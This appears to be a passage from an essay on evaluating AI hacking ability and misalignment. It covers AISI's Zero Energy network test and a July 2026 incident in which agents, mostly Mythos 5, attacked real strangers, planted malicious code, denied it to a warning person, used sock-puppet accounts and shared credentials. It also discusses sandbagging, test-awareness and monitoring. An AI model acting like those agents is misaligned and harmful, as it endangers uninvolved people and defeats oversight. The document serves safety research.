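| Model and safeguards | Claude, with safeguards that the group evaded | Astra, with cyber safeguards off | OpenAI, testers it trusts, or a thief with the weights |
| Scaffold | Custom, built for attacks | One that AISI thinks others could improve | Most skilled attackers |
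| Tools and permissions | Standard security tools and the internet | Standard security tools, no internet | Anyone, but a real attacker would also use the internet |
| Compute and attempts | Thousands of requests at peak, cost unknown | Median of $168 or $429 per successful run, depending on the model | Almost anyone |
| Human help | Experts who approved important steps | None | Anyone |
| Target environment | About 30 real organizations | One small, hardened network with no security team | Someone already inside an unusually well-built but unwatched company |

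The first row describes a state that has stolen Astra's weights, but the compute and human help in that row would suit someone working alone at home. Such a state would probably add specialists, a better scaffold and an internet connection, so the test underestimates what it could do. The public version has safeguards, and OpenAI makes Astra refuse more kinds of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. A state without stolen weights would have to deceive the model and avoid the monitoring, as GTG-1002 did for a while with Claude.

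That difference may not last. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, and an attacker could then remove the safeguards without stealing anything. The date is uncertain, since AISI measured a gap of several months in its study of open-weight models but warned that this doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

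### The advantages no attacker can count on

Zero Energy's setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into a machine at the edge of the network, though they still had no passwords. Real attackers sometimes get a similar position by buying access or tricking an employee, so the starting point is plausible. But they can't count on getting it at every target, and the test can't show how often Astra would have got that far without the error.

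AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September onward. Many real companies are also late with updates, so this second weakness gave the attacker less of an unrealistic advantage than it may seem.

The missing security team probably matters most. Suppose defenders had a 5% chance of catching and stopping an agent in each hour it worked. An attack that took 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would go unnoticed about 45% of the time. One that took 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would go unnoticed 11% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, would have a 76% chance of going unnoticed. The two models have the same success rate on Zero Energy, but the faster one could be four times as likely to succeed on a monitored network.

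This calculation assumes that both models trigger alarms at the same rate, but a faster agent might trigger more per hour. A state can also work slowly, perhaps spreading the same actions over several weeks to make them look like normal activity. Few tests give an agent time to do this.

Haigh says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it's possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without help. Both judgments fit the evidence, because Zero Energy had stronger protections than many real networks but no one monitoring them. A real company could therefore be easier or harder to attack.

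### Can a test put a ceiling on a state?

Skeptics can argue that no evaluator will ever measure the most a state could do with a model, because a state has options outside M, the configurations available to the test team. It may have private tools, information about the target, stolen model weights and knowledge of software flaws that nobody else has found. The team can't estimate how much these would add because the state keeps them secret.

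A state's money also matters, though perhaps less than people expect. A million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy at the median cost, but a test team can learn most of what it needs from a few dozen. A larger budget would help more on very long projects. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports AISI's finding that a task that takes a human expert an hour uses millions of tokens, and one that takes a week uses billions.

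If that pattern continued, a year-long task would use very roughly a trillion tokens or more. At GPT-6.2 Astra's average price on Zero Energy, a trillion tokens would cost about $2.3 million. A state could pay that for one important target, but an evaluator couldn't repeat such a test often. No public result shows whether the pattern holds for tasks that long.

Evaluators can respond by treating their results as lower bounds. AISI calls its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. This approach works well when a score is high. If an agent without human help can take over Zero Energy for $168, a state with the same model and starting position can do at least as much, so a developer can conclude, without knowing the state's secrets, that it should protect the weights.

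A low score is reassuring only if it is below the danger threshold by a safety margin. One way to choose the margin is to estimate how much a larger budget would raise the score. In AISI's earlier example, each doubling of the token budget added about 5 percentage points. At that rate, a state with 1,000 times the test team's token budget, or about ten doublings, would score about 50 points higher. A developer that considered a 60% success rate dangerous could therefore clear only models that scored below about 10%.

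A margin that large would have been practical for the models of a few years ago, but it is useless for Astra. It also covers only differences in budget, and the gain per doubling may change. Experts' expectations are not a reliable substitute. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete its easier company network in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts on a network that AISI expected to last into 2027.

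Government testers can reduce the uncertainty because they know some of the secret methods. The NCSC, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review Zero Energy's design. A government could go further and let its own hackers use a model in a classified test, then tell the developer how much the model helped them without revealing how. The public would have to trust the result, and the developer might not learn enough to fix the problem. The testers would also know their own country's methods much better than a rival's.

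The NCSC's review found no complete route to the target, and AISI's own checks missed the setup error, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Because even government experts can miss things, a classified test wouldn't set a strict upper limit, though it would be better evidence about a state than a public test.

Evaluators can also give the agent the results of a state's secret methods without knowing the methods themselves. They can start it inside the network or supply a working password. Zero Energy did something similar by accident. AISI now plans to test starting from both outside and inside the network. If the agent did much better from inside, the model would be far more useful to a state with its own ways in than to a criminal without them.

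This approach can't account for secret ways of improving the model itself. An evaluator can give an agent a stolen password, but can't reproduce the effect of a training method known only to a state's laboratory. That effect could be large, as Moonshot's gains from further training of Kimi K3 suggest, and a state that achieved similar gains would have no reason to publish them.

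## A model that built its own tools: the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

In every case so far, a person wanted the attack to happen. In July 2026, agents in an AISI test attacked strangers on the internet without anyone telling them to, using accounts and software that no tester had given them.

According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. In each of 122 runs across seven models, an agent had to find a flag hidden in a simulated network. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. The transcripts showed 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so they hadn't broken out of their sandbox.

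### What the agents built

The most serious run used Mythos 5 and lasted about 34 hours. According to The Hacker News, the agent searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise and found a software project whose name happened to match the range's theme. It concluded that a machine in the range would install updates from a related project, so it tried to get malicious code into that related project. Neither project had anything to do with AISI, so the attack couldn't have led to the flag even if it had worked.

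The agent wrote the malicious code, opened accounts under invented names and sent messages to the maintainers. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to vouch for the first. The maintainer rejected the code.

In another run, a Mythos 5 agent used a public code-hosting site to send commands to other machines, and put a malicious installer into 145 repositories. It also published a credential for its account. Agents in three other runs found and used the credential, and the first agent left them a note about how to share the account. The testers had meant these runs to be separate.

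### Why the counts don't compare the models

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The five other models took no such actions in their 44 runs.

The ten runs weren't independent, because the Sol agent was one of the agents that used the credential from the Mythos 5 run. Without that credential, Sol might have had no such runs. If the runs had all been independent and both models had faced the same conditions, chance alone would have given Mythos 5 at least nine of the ten only about 2% of the time.

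The conditions may not have been the same either. AISI accidentally gave some agents the wrong task instructions, which made the challenge look impossible to solve within its intended scope. Suppose both models overstep in 40% of runs with the wrong instructions and 5% of runs with the right ones. If 20 of the Mythos 5 runs and two of the Sol runs had the wrong instructions, we would expect about nine Mythos 5 runs and two Sol runs to overstep, even though the models behave the same way under the same instructions. The Hacker News notes that AISI doesn't present its figures as a comparison and hasn't established that the conditions matched.

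### A test for human misuse that caught something else

AISI gave the agent open internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers to reflect what a capable human attacker could do. These settings make sense for human-bounding elicitation, in which the testers stand in for people who want to misuse the model. But the finding was about propensity, because the agent targeted strangers when the testers wanted it to get a flag from a simulated network.

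The finding still has value with the classifiers off, because the model's own training stays in place. AISI had expected that training to make explicit rules about the internet unnecessary. But the incident can't show how often a customer would see such behavior with the classifiers on.

The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. He was more surprised that AISI had no network sandboxing (Willison, 2026). That is a fair criticism of the containment, but an evaluator still has to explain why 10 runs went out of bounds when 112 others with the same internet access did not.

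### Could the prompts explain it?

The prompts may help explain the agents' behavior. Besides the wrong instructions in some runs, the standard system prompt told agents, "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work." The task summary in the most serious run listed a few machines as off limits, all inside the test network. Out-Law reports that AISI hadn't told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet.

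After reading the prompt, the security expert Bruce Schneier concluded that the models had found loopholes instead of breaking rules. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, compares them to a genie that grants a wish in a way its owner didn't want. If loopholes are the whole explanation, clear rules should fix the problem. AISI has reason to doubt this, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

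*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers went back to the point just before the agent submitted its malicious code and replayed the run with simulated responses in place of the internet. They also added up to 16 clarifications to the notes the agent was working from, such as that the maintainers were outside the authorized targets and that the attack would affect real people. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays.

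So missing rules don't fully explain the behavior. But the replays may exaggerate how likely the model is to persist despite a rule, because they began when it was already committed to the attack and its notes still listed ways to continue. People also usually put rules in a prompt, where a model may give them more weight than a line in its own notes.

### Did the agent think the world was real?

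An agent that attacks a real person may have mistaken them for part of a simulation, rather than accepted harming someone real. AISI's transcripts contain evidence for both explanations. The Hacker News reports that the agent ruled out a different attack because it could cause real harm. But shortly before submitting its malicious code, the agent reasoned that the code-hosting site was probably real.

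Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer at the same point in the run. As they added clarifications, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that the attack would harm a real person, but it continued attacking just as often. When it argued that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often poor. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which is equally likely to be in a human programmer's project.

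The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" because the clearly invalid arguments always supported the conclusion that let the agent carry on. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training data and say their evidence is indirect. Their analysis also relies heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced its actions.

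The scaffold may have made the mistake harder to correct. When a long run fills the context window, the scaffold replaces the history with the model's own summary. Mythos 5's original summary called the maintainers "personas" and used the word "sim", so the next part of the run started with the model's guess presented as fact. The researchers replaced this wording before their replays. A test with only short tasks would never produce such a summary and could miss the problem.

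### The same scenarios for eight models

To find out whether other models would do the same, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each agent began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded how often it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
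|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

This is much better evidence of a difference between Mythos 5 and Sol than the July counts, because both models faced the same scenarios. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever attempted delivery. GPT-5.5 mostly ran into practical obstacles, so it might have tried if the attack had been easier, whereas Opus 5.5 usually rejected the attack itself.

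Every agent was already stuck on a hacking task, and some suspected that the situation was artificial, so these percentages don't describe ordinary work. In 89% of its runs, Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. The newer Claude models also suspected a test of their alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models' better scores could come from better behavior, recognizing the test, or both.

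### Anthropic's four incidents

*An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four similar incidents from Anthropic's own testing. The test prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In AISI's test, the access was deliberate, as *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) notes.

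The models made different mistakes:

- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. It mostly described its surroundings as a simulation.
- Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target.
- An internal research model decided that it was on a copy of the entire internet. It stopped when it realized this was wrong, although in most replays it kept attacking.
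- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely.

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as simulated. By September, it thought Claude's reasoning was biased and its behavior reckless, and it regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. When separate copies of Mythos 5 judged each tool result from the incident in isolation, they rated 79% of them likely to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified such evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions.

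Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence. AISI's incident had both, since agents shared an account and the main agent rewrote its earlier activity after the public warning. But in both incidents involving Mythos 5, the agent pursued its assigned goal by means that its operators would have forbidden. Neither is evidence that the model had a secret goal of its own. A test for hidden goals would need to look for actions that don't help with the assigned task.

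Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs. That is about 1 in 23,500 runs, compared with about 1 in 12 at AISI. Much of the gap could come from the denominators, because many of Anthropic's agents may never have used the connection, while AISI had opened internet access for all of its agents. AISI also counted milder actions than breaking into a company. An evaluator can't use either rate to estimate how likely agents are to overstep in general without knowing how many had both the opportunity and a reason to do so.

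The scaffold could also change the rate. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, and the model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A scaffold that repeats the rules at every step could therefore make the same model look much better behaved than a scaffold that states them once at the start of a 34-hour run.

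### Tools an agent is given and tools it can reach

AISI gave its agents a computer with standard security software, a command line, a way to run Python programs, and an internet connection for downloading the tools they needed. A test report's list of tools and permissions would include only these, but the agents also ended up with email accounts, code repositories, file-transfer services and, in three runs, another agent's credential.

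An evaluator can think of this as a growing set. Let T₀ be the tools that the testers provide, and let T₁ be T₀ plus everything the agent can build or obtain with those tools. T₂ adds whatever the agent can get with T₁, and so on:

T₀ ⊆ T₁ ⊆ T₂ ⊆ …

The tools the agent can reach are all those that appear in this sequence. An agent might use the internet to get an email address, use the address to open an account, and use the account to store programs. Each step is ordinary, but none of the results was in T₀.

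How far the sequence goes depends on the model. A weak model might fail to open an email account and stay close to T₀, while a stronger one with the same permissions could get much further. Testers who keep permissions the same for every model are therefore not holding the tools constant. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

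Even T₀ can change from run to run if agents leave things behind. The later agents that found the shared credential had a tool that the earlier ones didn't. Testers can prevent this on a simulated network by wiping it between runs, but they can't do that on the public internet.

This is a problem for the advice to ask first who controls the scaffold. With human attackers, the answer is usually clear before the attack starts. AISI controlled the scaffold at the start of the July runs, but by the end some agents relied on accounts and programs they had set up themselves. For a misaligned model, its permissions and the surrounding network matter more than who wrote the original software.

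### Agents that write their own plans

A misaligned model also has to work without an expert telling it what to do. In *Autonomous Adversary* (May 2026), Mamun, Gaber and colleagues measured how much difference an expert's guidance makes. They gave agents a foothold in a simulated Windows network and asked them to reach a protected file. Some agents followed a task list written by an expert. Others were "self-scaffolded", which here means they wrote their own task list, not their own tools. A third group was fully autonomous and also had to map the network without background notes.

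In the simpler of two scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each completed all nine of the expert's tasks. Sonnet completed 10 of its 20 tasks when it wrote its own list and 16 of 20 when fully autonomous. It used almost ten times as many tokens when fully autonomous as with the expert's list. In the harder scenario, all four models tested completed a larger share of the expert's tasks than of their own.

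The percentages are hard to compare, because an agent that writes its own list also decides how many tasks it is scored on. If it divides one easy job into five tasks, its score goes up even if its hacking doesn't improve. The results also come from the best of several runs, with models from late 2025. The expert's list didn't help every model, since Gemini 3 Pro completed 3 of the 9 expert tasks in the simpler scenario and 5 of the 9 it had set itself.

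In the most interesting run, Opus 4.5 wrote its own plan. It failed to get the administrator's password, which the expert's plan treated as a necessary step, but reached the file another way. An evaluator grading it against the expert's steps would have marked it down even though it reached the goal. Tests for misaligned models should therefore record what the agent has accomplished by the end, including anything the evaluators didn't think to list in advance.

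### A configuration for a misaligned model

An AI company's internal agents are a natural place to look for this threat because they may have access to valuable code and computing power and may run for long periods. A test can copy that deployment instead of imitating an outside attacker.

| Setting | AISI's July test | A test of internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Cyber classifiers off | The version that staff use, with its actual safeguards and monitoring |
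| Scaffold | One for hacking challenges | The company's own, which the agent may extend |
| Tools and permissions | Security software and the open internet | The permissions agents have at work, plus freedom to write or fetch tools inside containment |
| Compute and attempts | Runs of up to 34 hours or more | The same lengths and numbers of runs as in normal work |
| Human help | A difficult challenge and encouragement to persist | Ordinary requests from staff, with no malicious instruction |
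| Target environment | Two simulated networks, with the real internet within reach | A copy of the company's systems, with no assigned target |

AISI has started to build tests like this. It simulates models helping with safety research inside AI companies, and has used this method to check whether several Claude models would sabotage that research.

Ordinary tasks matter because a model that attacks strangers when it is stuck on a hacking challenge might never do so while fixing a billing system. But if the behavior is rare, a small test will probably miss it. If an agent overstepped once in 1,000 tasks, a test of 100 tasks would find nothing about 90% of the time, while a company that ran 10,000 tasks a day would have about 10 cases daily. An evaluator would need about 3,000 tasks without a single case to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000. The evaluator could get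 that many by simulating past work, as OpenAI did with its 54,000 Codex tasks.

Monitoring belongs in the configuration because it affects how much harm gets through. If an agent oversteps once in 1,000 tasks and monitors stop 95% of those cases, one harmful action gets through in every 20,000 tasks. But from that rate alone, an evaluator couldn't tell whether the model rarely overstepped or the monitors stopped most of its harmful actions. The difference matters if the monitors catch fewer cases than expected. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior in its incidents, but that some of the monitors that review transcripts afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

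The network is the hardest setting to get right. Open internet access is realistic but puts outsiders at risk, as the July test did. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) concludes from the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents that the test environment is part of the threat model. AISI now plans to require a justification for internet access and to watch runs as they happen. Testers can also supply a private copy of a public software library, so that agents can install what they want and write the rest themselves without contacting anyone outside. But a capable model may notice that the rest of the internet is missing or fake, and behave differently.

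### When the model may not be trying

Joshua Clymer's method for human attackers works because the testers want to succeed, and the criminals they stand in for cannot make them try less hard.

With a misaligned model, the evaluator has no such independent stand-in, because the model being tested also supplies the effort. If it underperforms on purpose (sandbagging), a low score may not reflect its ability. Hiring more testers doesn't solve this, since they all depend on the same model. A high score is still informative, because a model can't fake success on a properly checked task. Sandbagging therefore mainly makes low scores less reliable, and those are the scores that would reassure people.

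Good behavior raises the same problem. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share q of runs and never oversteps in those, but oversteps at rate r in the rest. Its overall rate is then (1 − q)r. If r is 30% and the model suspects a test in 90% of evaluation runs, evaluators will see a rate of 3%. In real work, where it might suspect a test only 1% of the time, the rate would be almost 30%. Järviniemi and colleagues can't rule out something like this for the newer Claude models. They recommend treating bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it knows the situation is simulated, because Mythos 5 also said this when real people were involved.

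Fine-tuning can repair part of the damage to capability tests. According to Clymer, one way to get a strong enough stand-in is to train the model on the dangerous task or a similar one. If the model succeeds in 1% of 10,000 practice attempts, training can reinforce those 100 successes, and a model that was holding back should start to show what it can do. This requires a reliable way to score the attempts and at least some successes, so it wouldn't work on a model that deliberately failed every time.

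The evaluator could get around that by training the model to imitate human experts, but this may only raise it to the experts' level. As Clymer warned, imitation could also hide a better strategy of the model's own. Imitation is most useful when experts can do the dangerous task well and have left many examples to copy. It is much less useful for long projects, where examples are scarce, or for abilities that go beyond any human's.

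Fine-tuning can't measure propensity in the same way, because training a model to attack changes the tendency the evaluator wants to measure. A model trained to misbehave can still help check whether the monitors and permissions would contain it. To estimate how often the real model would misbehave, the evaluator has to leave its weights unchanged and watch how it behaves on ordinary work.
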